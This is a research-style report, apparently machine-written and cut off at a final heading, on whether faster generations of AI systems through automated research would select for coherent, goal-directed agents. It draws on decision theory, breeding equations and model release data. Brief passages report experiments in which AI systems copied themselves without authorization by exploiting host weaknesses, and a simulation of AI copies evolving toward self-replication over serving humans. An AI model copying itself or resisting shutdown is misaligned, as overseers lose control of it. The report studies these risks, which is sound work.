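# Automated AI Research, Shorter Model Generations and Selection for Coherence

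## Coherence, generations and why selection between models is weak today

Automated AI research is work that AI systems do to produce better AI systems, such as writing code, running experiments and choosing which ideas to try. Some of this work now changes the systems that do it. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, for instance, coding agents modify their own code, test the modified versions and keep the successful changes for later rounds. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) treats this system as one of several early cases of AI that directs its own evolution. If loops like this shorten the time between generations of AI systems, any selection between generations will happen faster.

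According to an old argument in AI safety, selection and other pressures tend to make agents coherent, meaning roughly that they come to pursue one fixed set of goals in everything they do. Writers on AI risk worry about such agents because almost any fixed goal gives an agent reason to gather resources and resist shutdown. Whether more generations per year would produce such agents depends on what coherence is, whether anything rewards it, and how much selection between AI systems there is to speed up.

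### What coherence requires

Coherence is the degree to which a system's choices fit one stable set of preferences that a utility function could represent. A utility function gives each outcome a number, higher for outcomes the agent likes better. The classic result here is the expected utility theorem of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, which deals with lotteries, that is, with outcomes that come with known probabilities. An agent chooses as if it were maximizing the probability-weighted average of some utility function if and only if its preferences meet four conditions:

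1. Completeness: for any lotteries X and Y, the agent holds X at least as good as Y, or Y at least as good as X.
2. Transitivity: if the agent holds X at least as good as Y, and Y at least as good as Z, it holds X at least as good as Z.
3. Independence: if the agent strictly prefers X to Y, it also strictly prefers pX + (1 − p)Z to pY + (1 − p)Z, for any Z and any probability p between 0 and 1. Mixing the same third prospect into both sides does not change the ranking.
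4. Continuity: if the agent strictly prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then some mixture of X and Z beats Y, and some other mixture of them loses to Y.

Researchers use "coherent" in different senses. *Utility Engineering* (2025), a study of preferences in language models, reserves the word for preferences that are complete and transitive, and treats expected utility as a further property. The theorem is also all-or-nothing, whereas selection needs a property that comes in degrees. An agent that breaks transitivity once in ten thousand choices is, in the sense used here, more coherent than one that breaks it every day, although neither has a utility function in the strict sense.

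Failures of transitivity are the easiest to picture. Suppose a traveller prefers New York to Chicago, Memphis to New York, and Chicago to Memphis, and will pay a dollar for each move to a preferred city. Starting in Chicago, the traveller pays to go to New York, then to Memphis, then back to Chicago, and is now three dollars poorer and willing to pay for the same trip again. Philosophers call this a money pump. No utility function u fits these preferences, because it would need u(New York) > u(Chicago), u(Memphis) > u(New York) and u(Chicago) > u(Memphis), which together imply u(Chicago) > u(Chicago).

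### Do such losses press agents toward coherence?

The example of the three cities comes from the AI researcher Steve Omohundro. In *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a lecture on the paper "The Basic AI Drives", Omohundro (2009) drew from it the general rule that an agent either behaves as if it maximizes expected utility or is open to losing resources without gaining anything it values. Competitors gain by finding such weaknesses, so markets and biological evolution both tend to remove them. But Omohundro also noted that competition acts only on the flaws that some competitor is exploiting at the time, while an AI system that inspects its own design can look for every possible flaw and repair it in advance. The lecture's strong conclusion, that self-improving systems converge on the rational agent of economics, therefore depends on self-repair, because selection alone would remove only the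 incoherence that the environment happened to penalize.

Rohin Shah later objected that coherence rules nothing out, because any behavior maximizes some utility function. For example, a creature that lies twitching on the ground maximizes the function that assigns 1 to exactly those twitches and 0 to everything else. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, replied that internal preferences matter as well as outward behavior, and that the arguments need only shift probabilities. Grace describes an assistant program that buys a gym membership at $5 a week, upgrades to $7 for added morning classes, and then saves $1 by agreeing to go only in the evenings. Some invented preference could make sense of these choices. But if the program's preferences are just for a good membership and for its user to keep money, it now pays $6 for less than it had at $5,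 so it or its maker has a reason to change how it chooses.

Grace called this reason a force and named three routes by which it could act: the agent may reform itself, the process that produces the agent (design or selection) may favor coherence, and coherent agents may beat incoherent ones in competition. Grace discussed only self-reform in detail. She expected the other two routes, which are the ones selection would take, to be similar but had not thought them through. The size of the force is also uncertain. Grace observed that it has evidently not been strong enough to make humans coherent in hundreds of thousands of years. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) claims only a "non-zero pressure", which could still be too small to notice over any realistic number of generations.

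In *There are no coherence theorems*, the philosopher Elliott Thornley (writing as EJT) challenged the basis of the argument. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem links four conditions to a utility function, but it does not involve losses or exploitation. Showing that an agent that avoids losses must have a utility function also requires money pumps against agents that break each condition, and Thornley argued that the pump against incomplete preferences fails.

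An agent has incomplete preferences when it neither prefers one of two things nor is indifferent between them. Adding a small sweetener to one option can distinguish this from indifference. Someone indifferent between two ten-dollar pots will take whichever pot gains an extra dollar, but someone who cannot rank a Fabergé egg against a long-lost wedding album may still be unable to rank them when the egg comes with a dollar. In the supposed money pump, the agent turns down the egg plus the dollar for the album, then swaps the album for the egg alone, and has lost a dollar for nothing. Thornley replies that an agent can avoid this by never taking an option it prefers less than one it has already turned down. An agent with this policy keeps the album. It never has to act against a preference, provided that its strict preferences are transitive and that it can foresee the trades and reason backward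 from the last of them. The best money pumps for the other three conditions, by the philosopher Johan Gustafsson, assume Completeness, so Thornley thinks they fail as well.

Commenters on the post objected that theorems about coherent agents plainly exist, whatever they are called, and that a very powerful system might violate the conditions only in cases that never matter. The second point seems right, and it is another reason to treat coherence as a matter of degree. Thornley attributes losses from poor foresight to the agent's ignorance rather than its preferences. But a loss lowers a candidate's score whatever its cause, and an agent that keeps no record of past offers cannot follow the policy at all. Selection could therefore still act on agents with incomplete preferences, but it might favor a better memory or a more cautious trading rule without filling the gaps in those preferences.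 The arguments thus support a pressure against costly cycles, like the traveller's, more than a pressure toward a full utility function.

### What selection needs, and where it can act

*The Selfish Machine?*, by Boudry and Friederich, starts from the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: individuals vary, some variants survive and reproduce more than others, and offspring resemble their parents in whatever made the difference. Applied to coherence, these conditions require that candidate AI systems differ in coherence, that the more coherent ones are kept more often, and that systems built from them inherit some of the difference. If any condition is missing, selection will not raise coherence, however many rounds there are.

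Researchers disagree about whether AI development meets the conditions. The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argued that it does, and AI Safety Book's *Evolutionary Pressures* summarizes the reasoning: there are many AI systems, they differ, and later ones retain traits of earlier ones through learning or direct copying. *Flawed in Nature, Perfect through Evolution* (2026) counters that modern AI has no natural source of heritable variation, because many models are single, monolithic entities. *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence* (2026) identifies generations in the geneticist's sense wherever developers retrain models on the output of other models or average models' weights together. Much of the disagreement is about which population to consider. Successive and rival models differ and borrow from one another, whereas a million running copies of one model are identical, so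 there is no variation among them to select.

A lineage is a line of AI systems in which each builds on, or is shaped by, an earlier one. An effective generation is one round in which developers or AI systems produce variants, keep some, and let those shape the next variants. Some searches look evolutionary but don't have generations of this kind. Lo and Zhao open with OpenAI's 2026 announcement that roughly 10,000 of its agents, building on one another's promising results, had reached a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize problem in about 88 hours. Those agents passed on mathematics, whereas a lineage of AI systems requires passing on all or part of an AI system.

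Something like selection happens at several levels, beginning inside a single training run. Gradient descent adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behavior, in small steps that lower its error or raise its reward. It keeps only one set of weights, so it doesn't choose among rival candidates, but it has a similar effect because it strengthens whatever patterns of behavior earn reward. This could well make a model more coherent without any selection between models. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) points out that developers generally collect preference data by making people choose between two alternatives, with no way to call them incomparable. A single reward score fitted to such data ranks every pair of answers or ties them, so training on that score may push a model toward complete preferences.

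The next level is the choice among checkpoints or scaffolds. A checkpoint is a saved version of a model's weights during or after training. A scaffold is the prompts, tools and code around a model that make it work as an agent. Developers test several of either and continue from the better ones. The Darwin Gödel Machine works at this level, because the agent's code changes from round to round. The level after that is the choice among released models. Customers and independent programmers choose which to use, and a model's success affects what developers build next. The last level is competition among developers. A company whose models sell can pay for the next training run, and its methods spread or die out with the company.

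The speed of generations matters for selection between generations, which acts at levels from checkpoints and scaffolds up to developers. Gradient descent produces differences that this selection can act on, but more generations per year do not in themselves give any one model more training.

### Why the selection is weak now

Selection for coherence between AI models is weak today, and the plainest reason is that nobody is choosing models for it. Selection for other traits may be quite strong, since a model that writes poor code will not last long on the market. Boudry and Friederich compare AI development to the domestication of animals, in which the breeder controls reproduction and the outcome depends on what the breeder wants. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, in *Evolvable AI: Threats of a New Major Transition in Evolution*, make a similar distinction between "breeder" scenarios and "ecosystem"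 scenarios, in which selection arises in open environments and human control erodes. They argue that many parties select, at different stages. As Boudry quotes them in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, firms may select for docility, platforms for engagement, adversaries for offensive capability, and markets for speed of release. Boudry replies that this is still breeding, only with many breeders. On either view, consistency of preferences is not among the traits listed. It could rise as a by-product if coherent systems also did better on the traits people do select for, but that would need separate evidence.

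Selection is also weak because there are few generations and few candidates in each. Counted by main version numbers, the best-known model families have gone through fewer than ten generations, and a full-sized training run costs too much for a developer to make dozens and discard all but one. If a laboratory picks the best of four checkpoints by coding score, and coding score is unrelated to coherence, the winner's expected coherence is the average of the four. Any difference from that average is luck, and the next round may undo it. Lo and Zhao prove that in large populations, selection on fixed inherited behavior can take arbitrarily long when the individuals with the best behavior start out rare, because it works by spreading those individuals. In a pool of four checkpoints, a rare type will usually be absent.

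Inheritance is also loose, because developers change the architecture, data and training method between generations and take ideas from competitors. Boudry and Friederich argue that these large changes and borrowed ideas mix the lines of descent so much that natural selection "loses traction". Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, expects that advanced AI systems may design descendants that have little in common with their parents after a single generation. A slight advantage in coherence that was selected for in one generation could therefore be lost in the next redesign. A redesign could also greatly increase coherence in one step if the designers wanted that, but the increase would then come mainly from their aims rather than from selection.

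Müller and colleagues do not find the present situation reassuring. In their later *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit prompting, and others in which they did so without authorization by exploiting weaknesses in the host computers. They grant that this is not yet a result of evolution. Self-copying still matters for coherence. Although incoherence does not count against a model under breeding if the model pleases its users, a money pump would be a real danger among systems that spread on their own and lived off the resources they could hold, and Omohundro's competitors would have something to exploit.

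Automated research would add rounds of selection to each year, but if each round has almost no effect on coherence, ten times as many rounds will still have little effect. Automation could also change the rounds themselves. If variants were easier to produce, there would be more candidates to choose from. AI designers might copy their predecessors much less faithfully than human engineers do, or more faithfully. Quick tests might be less accurate than slow ones. Together with the shorter cycle, these changes could make selection for coherence strong, or they could leave coherence with no part in the choice and only make the choice more frequent.

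## How generation time enters the rate of selection

Animal breeders worked out long ago how the speed of selection depends on the length of a generation. The yearly form of their breeder's equation gives the expected gain per year in the trait they select:

ΔG = i · r · σ / L

- ΔG is the yearly rise in the population's average inherited value. A candidate's inherited value is the part of its quality that it passes on, leaving out luck and good feeding.
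- i is the selection intensity, which is how far the chosen candidates' average score lies above that of all candidates, in standard deviations.
- r is the accuracy, the correlation between candidates' scores and their inherited values. It is 1 for a perfect test and 0 for a useless one.
- σ is the standard deviation of inherited values among the candidates.
- L is the generation interval, the average time in years from one generation to the next.

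Schefers (2012) uses the same quantities to explain progress in dairy cattle. The gain per generation is i · r · σ, and dividing it by the generation time L, in years, gives the gain per year. Suppose a laboratory keeps the best of three candidates (i is then about 0.85), its test has an accuracy r of 0.7, and inherited quality has a standard deviation σ of one point. Each generation gains about 0.6 points, so four generations a year gain 2.4 points and fifty gain 30. Adding candidates has a much weaker effect, since choosing the best of a thousand instead of the best of three raises i only from 0.85 to about 3.2.

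This arithmetic assumes that i, r and σ stay the same when L shrinks, but breeders found that they may not. A bull gives no milk, so the most accurate way to judge one is to wait until its daughters grow up and are milked, which raises r but also lengthens L. As van der Weft (2017) recounts, Dickerson and Hazel argued in 1944 that such progeny testing was not obviously the better scheme. With few test matings per bull, the extra accuracy did not make up for the lost time. Robertson and Rendel revisited the question in 1950 for much larger breeding units, of 2,000 cows for example, which the new technique of artificial insemination would make possible. A developer choosing between a quick benchmark and a month of trial use faces the same trade-off between accuracy and time.

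### Coherence as a by-product

Since developers do not select for coherence, the breeder's equation matters here mainly in its form for a correlated response, a change in a trait that nobody selects:

ΔY = i · r · ρ · σ_Y / L

ΔY is the yearly change in the unselected trait, here coherence. The intensity i and the accuracy r still refer to the trait developers test, such as coding ability. σ_Y is the standard deviation of inherited coherence among the candidates, and ρ is the correlation across candidates between inherited coding ability and inherited coherence.

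If ρ is 0.1 and the other values are as before, coherence rises by about 0.06 standard deviations per generation. The annual rise is then 0.24 standard deviations at four generations a year and 3 at fifty. If ρ is zero, the expected change is zero at any speed, and if ρ is negative, shorter generations make coherence fall faster. A correlation too weak to notice over a few generations could therefore have a large effect over fifty.

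Such a by-product can become large, as it did in dairy cattle. *Genome changes due to artificial selection in U.S. Holstein cattle* reports that the annual milk yield of U.S. Holsteins rose by 79 percent between 1964 and 2004, from 6,309 to 11,324 kilograms. Over the same forty years, which is only about seven generations at five or six years each, fertility fell steadily, and cows in 2004 needed about 30 days longer to conceive than cows in 1964. The University of Minnesota had kept one line of Holsteins unselected since 1964, under the same management as a line that it selected for milk. The paper reports that neither yield nor fertility changed in the unselected line, so poorer housing or feed cannot explain the selected line's decline in fertility.

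Breeders later reversed the trend by selecting for fertility directly. A correlated response is how a trait changes when nobody selects on it directly, so ρ would matter much less if developers began to test for coherence and select for or against it.

### Changes between parent and descendant

The breeder's equation leaves out any systematic difference between parents and their descendants. That is a reasonable simplification for cattle, but a poor one for AI systems that people or other AI systems deliberately redesign. The Price equation, named after George Price, includes such differences:

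Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) / w̄ + E(w · Δz) / w̄

Here z is an individual's value for some trait, z̄ is the population average, and Δz̄ is the change in that average over one generation. An individual's fitness w is the number of descendants it leaves, and w̄ is the average fitness. Cov(w, z), the covariance of fitness and the trait, is positive when individuals with more of the trait leave more descendants. Δz is the average trait value of an individual's descendants minus the individual's own value, and E is the average over all parents. The first part of the sum is the selection term, and the second is the transmission term, which Harris calls the mutation term.

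Suppose four agents score 40, 50, 60 and 70 on a test of coherence, averaging 55. A developer keeps the agents that scored 50 and 70, because they write the best code, and makes two new versions of each. The kept agents average 60, so the selection term is +5. If the new versions score 3 points lower than their parents on average, the transmission term is −3 and average coherence rises by 2. If they had scored 8 points lower, average coherence would have fallen by 3, even though the developer happened to keep the more coherent agents.

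The selection and transmission terms both measure change per generation, so dividing them by the generation time L gives rates that both rise as L gets shorter. If each redesign loses a little coherence, fifty redesigns a year lose more than four do. Shortening the generation does not by itself determine which term is larger, so it would favor coherence only if selection already outweighed transmission or if the shorter generation changed the balance between them.

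Harris uses the equation to show when average fitness must rise. If descendants copy their parents exactly, the transmission term is zero and average fitness grows each generation by the variance in fitness divided by its mean, which is never negative. This is a version of a theorem by the biologist Ronald Fisher. Without exact copying, average fitness can fall. Harris's simplest example is a chain of programs in which each designs a single successor. Fitness along the chain can take any values, even a series that falls toward zero, because there are never two programs to select between. A laboratory that replaced its only model with one successor after another would be in much the same position, and all the change in its models would be due to transmission.

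Researchers can measure the selection and transmission terms separately if they know every individual's parent. Mirmomeni, Punch and Adami (2014), in *Is information a selectable trait?*, measured them in Avida, a virtual environment in which small computer programs copy themselves, mutate and compete for processing time. They followed populations of 400 programs and compared traits including the information each program's code held about its environment, the length of that code, and a marker built to have no effect on success. Selection was strong on information, weak on length and absent on the marker. Because most mutations harm a useful trait, the transmission term often opposes selection, and the trait's average stops changing when the two cancel. More generations per year would bring a population to that balance sooner but would not change where it lies, provided that selection and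 mutation per generation stayed the same.

Mirmomeni and colleagues also found that selection on an arbitrary trait can change direction within one experiment. A developer could measure selection on coherence in a family of AI agents the same way, if it kept full records of descent, including those of discarded versions.

### How long a favored type takes to spread

Some differences between AI systems are a matter of kind, such as whether a trading agent keeps a record of past offers. Let x be the share of agents with a record, so that x/(1 − x) is the ratio of agents with a record to agents without one. If having a record gives a constant advantage, the natural logarithm of this ratio rises by a fixed amount s every generation. An s of 0.1 means that agents with a record leave about 10.5 percent more descendants per generation than agents without one. *On measuring selection in experimental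 evolution* (Chevin, 2010) shows that, under a constant advantage, the ratio grows exponentially while the share follows an S-shaped logistic curve.

When a favored type's share grows from 1 percent to 50 percent, its ratio to the rest rises from 1 to 99 to 1 to 1, and the logarithm of that ratio rises from about −4.6 to 0. This growth therefore takes about 4.6/s generations. With s = 0.1 that is 46 generations, which take 11.5 years at four generations a year or 11 months at fifty. The early rise is easy to miss, since the first ten generations bring the share only from 1 percent to 2.7 percent. A type that starts at one in ten thousand needs twice as long to reach half the population.

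Shorter generations speed up selection only if the advantage accrues per generation rather than per year. Suppose instead that customers move from one type of agent to the other at a steady pace, so that the logarithm of the ratio rises by 0.4 a year however often developers release new versions. At four generations a year, this gives the same s = 0.1 as before. At fifty a year, each generation contributes only 0.008, so the rise takes 575 generations, which is still 11.5 years.

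Biologists have often confused these units. Multiplying a yearly advantage by the generation time gives the advantage per generation, but Chevin found that six of nine articles on microbes and other small organisms gave too little information to recover either figure. Even when the figures are known, the choice between units can matter. Fink and Manhart (2026), in *Quantifying microbial fitness in high-throughput experiments*, simulated yeast mutants competing with the normal strain and calculated each mutant's advantage per laboratory growth cycle and per generation of the normal strain. The two measures agreed well overall but ranked some mutants quite differently, because a mutant can affect how much its rival grows during a cycle.

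For AI systems, the advantage is probably per generation when a test at the end of every round determines which versions continue, as in the Darwin Gödel Machine. It is more likely to be per year when success depends on sales, contracts or building data centers. Automated research could make rounds of testing much more frequent without making customers change their minds any faster.

### Simulated selection times for AI lineages

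*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) proves a more general form of the 4.6/s rule for a model in which success varies at random from one generation to the next. The expected number of generations before a favored type catches up with a rival is at least log(1/z₀) divided by its average advantage per generation, where z₀ is the favored type's starting size relative to the rival's. When z₀ is 1/99, log(1/z₀) is about 4.6, as in the simpler rule.

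Lo and Zhao also simulated how long selection takes, although the trait was not coherence. In their model, copies of an AI system either perform a service for humans and replicate less, or devote everything to replicating. Occasionally a shock hits every copy at once, and humans are more likely to restore the copies that served them. Lineages differ in how often their copies serve. The simulation began with 101 types, from never serving to always serving, and ran for 40 generations with penalties for self-directed behavior and rewards for service. Lo and Zhao then removed the penalties and rewards and let selection continue.

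Selection now favored serving less often, with best shares of 0.48, 0.20 and 0.38 in the three settings, but the population changed slowly. Over the first 50 generations, the average share was still at least 0.87 in every setting. The median time to come within 0.05 of the best share ranged from 600 to 2,200 generations. Lo and Zhao treat an AI generation as one cycle of training and deployment, lasting between three months and a year. At four generations a year, 600 to 2,200 generations would take 150 to 550 years, and at fifty a year 12 to 44 years.

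The second conversion is reliable only if nothing about a generation changes except its length. Lo and Zhao warn that their results depend on the unit of time, because the chance of a shock and the cost of service are both measured per cycle. When humans offer restoration but no other reward, the share of service that selection favors is at most the chance of a shock divided by the cost. With a 10 percent chance and a 20 percent cost, the limit is 0.5. Suppose that shocks arrive at a fixed rate per year and the number of cycles rises from four a year to fifty. The chance of a shock in any one cycle drops to 0.8 percent, and if the cost per cycle does not change, the limit drops to 0.04. In this case, a shorter generation changes what selection favors as well as how quickly selection acts.

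Selection is also much slower than other ways of changing a population. In their companion paper on the speed of adaptation, Lo and Zhao start with one individual in ten thousand already suited to a changed environment and measure how long the population takes to recover 99 percent of its lost growth. Selection alone took about 145 generations. The time fell to 22 generations when the other individuals also closed a tenth of their remaining gap each generation by learning, and passed on what they had learned. It fell to 6.2 when they first tried one random improvement per generation, and to 3.9 when they tried ten and kept the best.

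Most of this saving comes through the transmission term, because descendants start out better than their parents. Shorter generations would speed it up only if the system still closed a tenth of the gap in each generation. An AI system that needs a month of training to learn that much will not learn it in a week just because its developer releases new versions weekly.

A larger search can also lengthen each generation. Lo and Zhao point out that extra variants need not add time if the system evaluates them in parallel, but they do if it evaluates them one after another. In their example, going from one variant to ten cuts the number of generations needed by a factor of about 1.6, so it saves time only if each generation becomes less than about 1.6 times as long.

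### Where shorter generations stop helping

Halving L may raise the rate of gain by far less than the doubling that the breeder's equation seems to imply. A simple illustrative model shows why. Its numbers do not come from measurements of AI systems.

Suppose that all candidates in a generation start from the same parent and then drift apart through many small, independent changes. The variance of their inherited quality builds up at a rate V per year, so after a generation of L years it is V·L. A test then scores each candidate with random error of variance E, which makes the variance of the scores V·L + E. The candidates that the developer keeps score i · √(V·L + E) above average. Only part of that lead is inherited, namely the fraction V·L / (V·L + E), and the rest is luck. Multiplying the two gives the gain per generation, and dividing by L gives the gain per year:

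yearly response = i · V / √(V·L + E)

This is the breeder's equation again, with σ equal to √(V·L) and the accuracy r equal to √(V·L / (V·L + E)). A shorter generation now lowers both σ and r, because the candidates have had less time to diverge and the test has smaller differences to detect. The table uses i = 0.85 (the best of three), V = 1 and E = 0.25.

| Generations per year | Accuracy | Gain per generation | Gain per year |
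|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.89 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| 4 | 0.71 | 0.30 | 1.20 |
| 12 | 0.50 | 0.12 | 1.47 |
| 50 | 0.27 | 0.03 | 1.64 |

Going from 4 to 50 generations a year multiplies the number of rounds by 12.5 but raises the yearly gain only from 1.20 to 1.64. The gain cannot exceed i · V / √E, which is 1.70, however short the generations become. At 50 generations a year, the candidates are nearly identical, and noise mostly determines which one the developer chooses. The model also overstates the gain from short generations, because it assumes each test stays as precise as before, whereas a fixed yearly testing budget would have to cover more tests.

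Better tests would help, but they would not make the yearly gain proportional to the number of generations. Even with no test error, the gain rises with the square root of that number, so going from 4 to 50 generations a year multiplies it by about 3.5.

The assumption that differences need time to build up matters more. If every round produced new variants with the same spread, however quickly it followed the last, each generation would still gain 0.30, and fifty generations a year would gain 15. Both cases probably occur in AI development. An AI agent can rewrite another agent's prompts in many ways within minutes, so scaffolds may get a fresh spread of variants each round. Checkpoints saved an hour apart in the same training run have had little time to diverge.

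Judging by the model, automated research would have its largest effect through more varied candidates rather than more frequent selection. If AI researchers doubled V by trying out twice as many new ideas in a year, the gain at fifty generations a year would rise from 1.64 to about 3.2, a much larger improvement than shortening the cycle would bring.

All of these gains are in the tested score. Coherence would share in them only to the extent that it correlates with that score. The combined scenarios later in this report cover how large that share might be.

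### What happened when dairy cattle generations got shorter

Dairy breeders have shortened cattle generations. Until about 2009 they relied on progeny tests, which meant waiting for a bull's daughters to give milk. Genomic selection, which predicts an animal's merit from DNA markers, then let them choose bulls without that wait. Within seven years, the average age of the sires of young US Holstein bulls fell from about seven years to less than two and a half, and the average age of the bulls' dams fell from about four years to nearly two and a half.

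*Impact of Genomic Selection on Genetic Gain of Net Merit* (Ruiz-López, García-Ruiz and colleagues, 2018) followed the change using records of more than 36 million Holstein cows. The study measured merit with Net Merit, a dollar index that combines milk production with health, fertility and other traits. Because bulls and cows have different generation intervals, it tracked four groups of parents separately. Each group's selection differential is how far the chosen parents' inherited merit lay above the average, which corresponds to i · r · σ in the breeder's equation. The gain per year is the sum of the four differentials divided by the sum of the four intervals.

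| US Holsteins | 2006–2010 | 2011–2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Interval, sires of bulls | 6.6 years | 3.1 years |
| Interval, sires of cows | 6.7 years | 5.3 years |
| Interval, dams of bulls | 4.0 years | 3.0 years |
| Interval, dams of cows | 3.7 years | 3.5 years |
| Sum of intervals | 21.0 years | 14.9 years |
| Sum of selection differentials | $845 | $1,290 |
| Gain per year | about $40 | about $87 |

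Shorter intervals explain less than half of this improvement. With the old differentials and the new intervals, the yearly gain would have been about $57. The rest came from larger differentials, so breeders were also choosing more accurately or more strictly. The Council on Dairy Cattle Breeding's *The Effect of Genomics* reports similar gains for bulls on the market, $40.33 a year from 2005 to 2010 and $79.20 a year from 2016 to 2020, and attributes the increase to greater accuracy, higher selection intensity and the shorter interval.

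The improvement differed between traits. Cole reports in *How genomics transformed intensive dairy genetic improvement* that the rate of gain in US Holstein bulls almost doubled for protein yield and rose by about half for fat yield. It rose three- to fourfold for fertility, lifespan and udder health, which have low heritability. A shorter interval alone would have sped up every trait by the same factor, so the difference must come from how well breeders could now judge each trait and how much weight they gave it.

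The same technology had less effect in smaller populations. In the records Ruiz-López and colleagues used, which covered about 600,000 Brown Swiss cows, the total of the four intervals fell only from 25.2 to 21.6 years and the differentials hardly changed, so the yearly gain rose by about a fifth.

When French cattle breeders shortened generations, yearly genetic gain rose less than proportionally. Doublet, Croiseau and colleagues (2019), in *The impact of genomic selection on genetic diversity and genetic gain*, compared bulls of three breeds before and after breeders adopted genomic selection. Generation intervals fell by factors of 1.7, 1.9 and 2, while yearly gain rose by 50, 71 and 33 percent. The gain per generation must therefore have fallen, by about a tenth in the first two breeds and by a third in the last, the French Holsteins.

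Even so, cattle did much better than the ceiling in the illustrative model would suggest, partly because of biology. Each calf receives a random half of each parent's genes, so every generation brings a new spread of inherited differences, however young the parents are. Breeders also had a new test, based on DNA markers, before they shortened the cycle. If they had bred from two-year-old bulls in 1990, with neither daughters to judge them by nor DNA markers, generations would have been shorter, but breeders would have known much less about which bulls to choose.

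## How long a generation lasts today, from new base models to five-hour checkpoints

Cattle breeders can measure the generation interval directly because every calf has two parents with known birth dates. AI systems have no such natural unit, so the time selection takes depends on what counts as a generation. The favored type in the earlier example needs about 46 generations to grow from 1 percent of a population to half of it. If a generation is a new base model every fourteen months, roughly OpenAI's interval before GPT-5.5, that growth takes more than fifty years. If a generation is a new checkpoint every five hours, as in one commercial coding model, the same growth takes less than ten days.

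### What counts as a generation

Four kinds of change to an AI system might count as an effective generation.

| Change | What passes on | What varies | Who chooses | Rough cycle today |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New base model | Methods, code and data, usually no weights | Architecture, size, data | The developer, mostly before training starts | About a year |
| Post-trained release on the same base | The base's weights and much of the training recipe | Practice tasks, rewards, example answers | The developer, using tests | One to three months |
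| Checkpoint updated from use | All the weights, slightly altered | What the model learned from its latest users | The developer, using tests for regressions | Hours |
| Changed scaffold | All code and prompts outside the edit | Prompts, tools, memory | The developer, and users who switch features on | Days to weeks |

A base model is the product of pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict the text in a huge collection. Post-training then shapes the base's behavior, largely through reinforcement learning, which makes outputs that earn a high reward more likely. Both stages must be completed before a new base reaches users. According to EconoTimes' *Musk Says Grok 4.8 Enters Reinforcement Learning Before Limited Rollout* (2026), xAI's Grok 4.8 had only just finished pretraining in November 2026, and Elon Musk attributed the delay partly to a rewrite of the training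 software.

The fourteen-month figure comes from The Next Web's *OpenAI launches GPT-5.5, its first fully retrained base model since GPT-4.5*, and is the time between GPT-4.5's release in February 2025 and GPT-5.5's in April 2026. DataNorth's *OpenAI Releases GPT-5.5* adds that versions 5.1 to 5.4 all refined the same base, though DataNorth is a consultancy and may not know how OpenAI trained its models. If it is right, those four releases were a single generation for any trait that pretraining fixes, such as the basic architecture. Coherence could depend on the base, on post-training or on both, so nobody can yet tell which count of generations applies to it.

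The ancestry of Composer, a coding model from the company Cursor, is better documented. Cursor released the original Composer in October 2025, version 1.5 in February 2026 and version 2 a month later (offthegridxp, 2026, *How Good is Cursor's Composer 2?*). Version 2.5 followed in May. According to Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5*, versions 2 and 2.5 both started from the same checkpoint of Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot. For version 2.5, Cursor also followed the training recipe it had published for Composer 2, according to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*. Version 2.5 therefore inherited version 2's recipe but not its weights. The two versions count as one generation for anything settled by Moonshot's pretraining, but as two for anything that depends on Cursor's recipe.

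Scaffolds change faster than named models. Codersera's *OpenAI May 2026* (2026), a vendor's blog post, counts four releases of the command-line version of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, between April 23 and May 28, or about one every nine days. Some scaffold changes could affect coherence. In September 2026, 9to5Mac described an experimental Codex feature that lets GPT-6 Astra keep searchable notes when a task exceeds the amount of text the model can read at once. OpenAI planned to make it the default within weeks. Thornley's policy for avoiding money pumps depends on a record of this kind.

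A scaffold, or agent harness, can also outlast the models inside it. SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor in August 2026, as Cursor (2026) announced. Bonifacic (2026), in *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified*, reports that the product became Grok Build in November but kept its agent harness. A count of the harness's generations would therefore continue through the change of owner and name.

### Release dates and the interval within a lineage

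AI companies now release models far more often than they did three years ago. *The Release Clock* (Segreto, 2026) dates 67 flagship releases from seven developers between March 2023 and July 2026. The average gap between one release and the next, whoever made it, fell from 38 days in 2023 to 29 in 2024, 14 in 2025 and 8 in the first half of 2026.

This gap is not a generation interval. In a town where a baby is born every eight days, a human generation still lasts decades, and if more families move in, births become more frequent although nobody has children any younger. Segreto similarly attributes much of the apparent acceleration in AI to more companies entering the field, and finds that the gap shrinks further when four more developers are counted. The gaps within single companies are longer, but they have also shortened. Anthropic's fell from 116 days in 2024 to 55 in 2025 and 29 in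 2026, and OpenAI's fell from 103 to 52 to 35 over the same years.

Anthropic's own dates support the last of its figures. Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026) list six model launches from February 5 to June 30, with an average gap of 29 days. Anthropic launched five more models by October 7, and the average gap over the whole period was 24 days. OpenAI seems to have sped up as well. It announced GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6 Sol and Luna, and GPT-6.1 Sol separately, and Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026) dates the release of GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol for programmers to November 18. Because GPT-6 Astra came out in September, the gaps between these four launches averaged at most 26 days.

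Other counting rules give quite different numbers. SwiftAlerts' *Plotting AI model release cadence* (2026) leaves out minor versions and counts six releases a year for Anthropic and five for OpenAI in mid-2026, or about one every two months for each company. Keenable's *From one frontier model every 17 days to one every 4* (2026), an automatically generated report, includes many more models and counts 84 releases in 2025, compared with Segreto's 24. It also tracks the time between models that took the lead on one benchmark index. That gap averaged 147 days at the end of 2024, 16 at the end of 2025 and 28 by July 2026.

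Names are an unreliable guide too, because two names can refer to the same weights. *Behold Mythos!* explains that Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 are the same model with different safeguards, and OpenAI (2026) describes GPT-5.5 Pro as GPT-5.5 with a setting that runs more computation in parallel. A model can also change but keep its name, as GPT-5.5 Instant did on May 28, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026).

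### A worked count: Claude Opus

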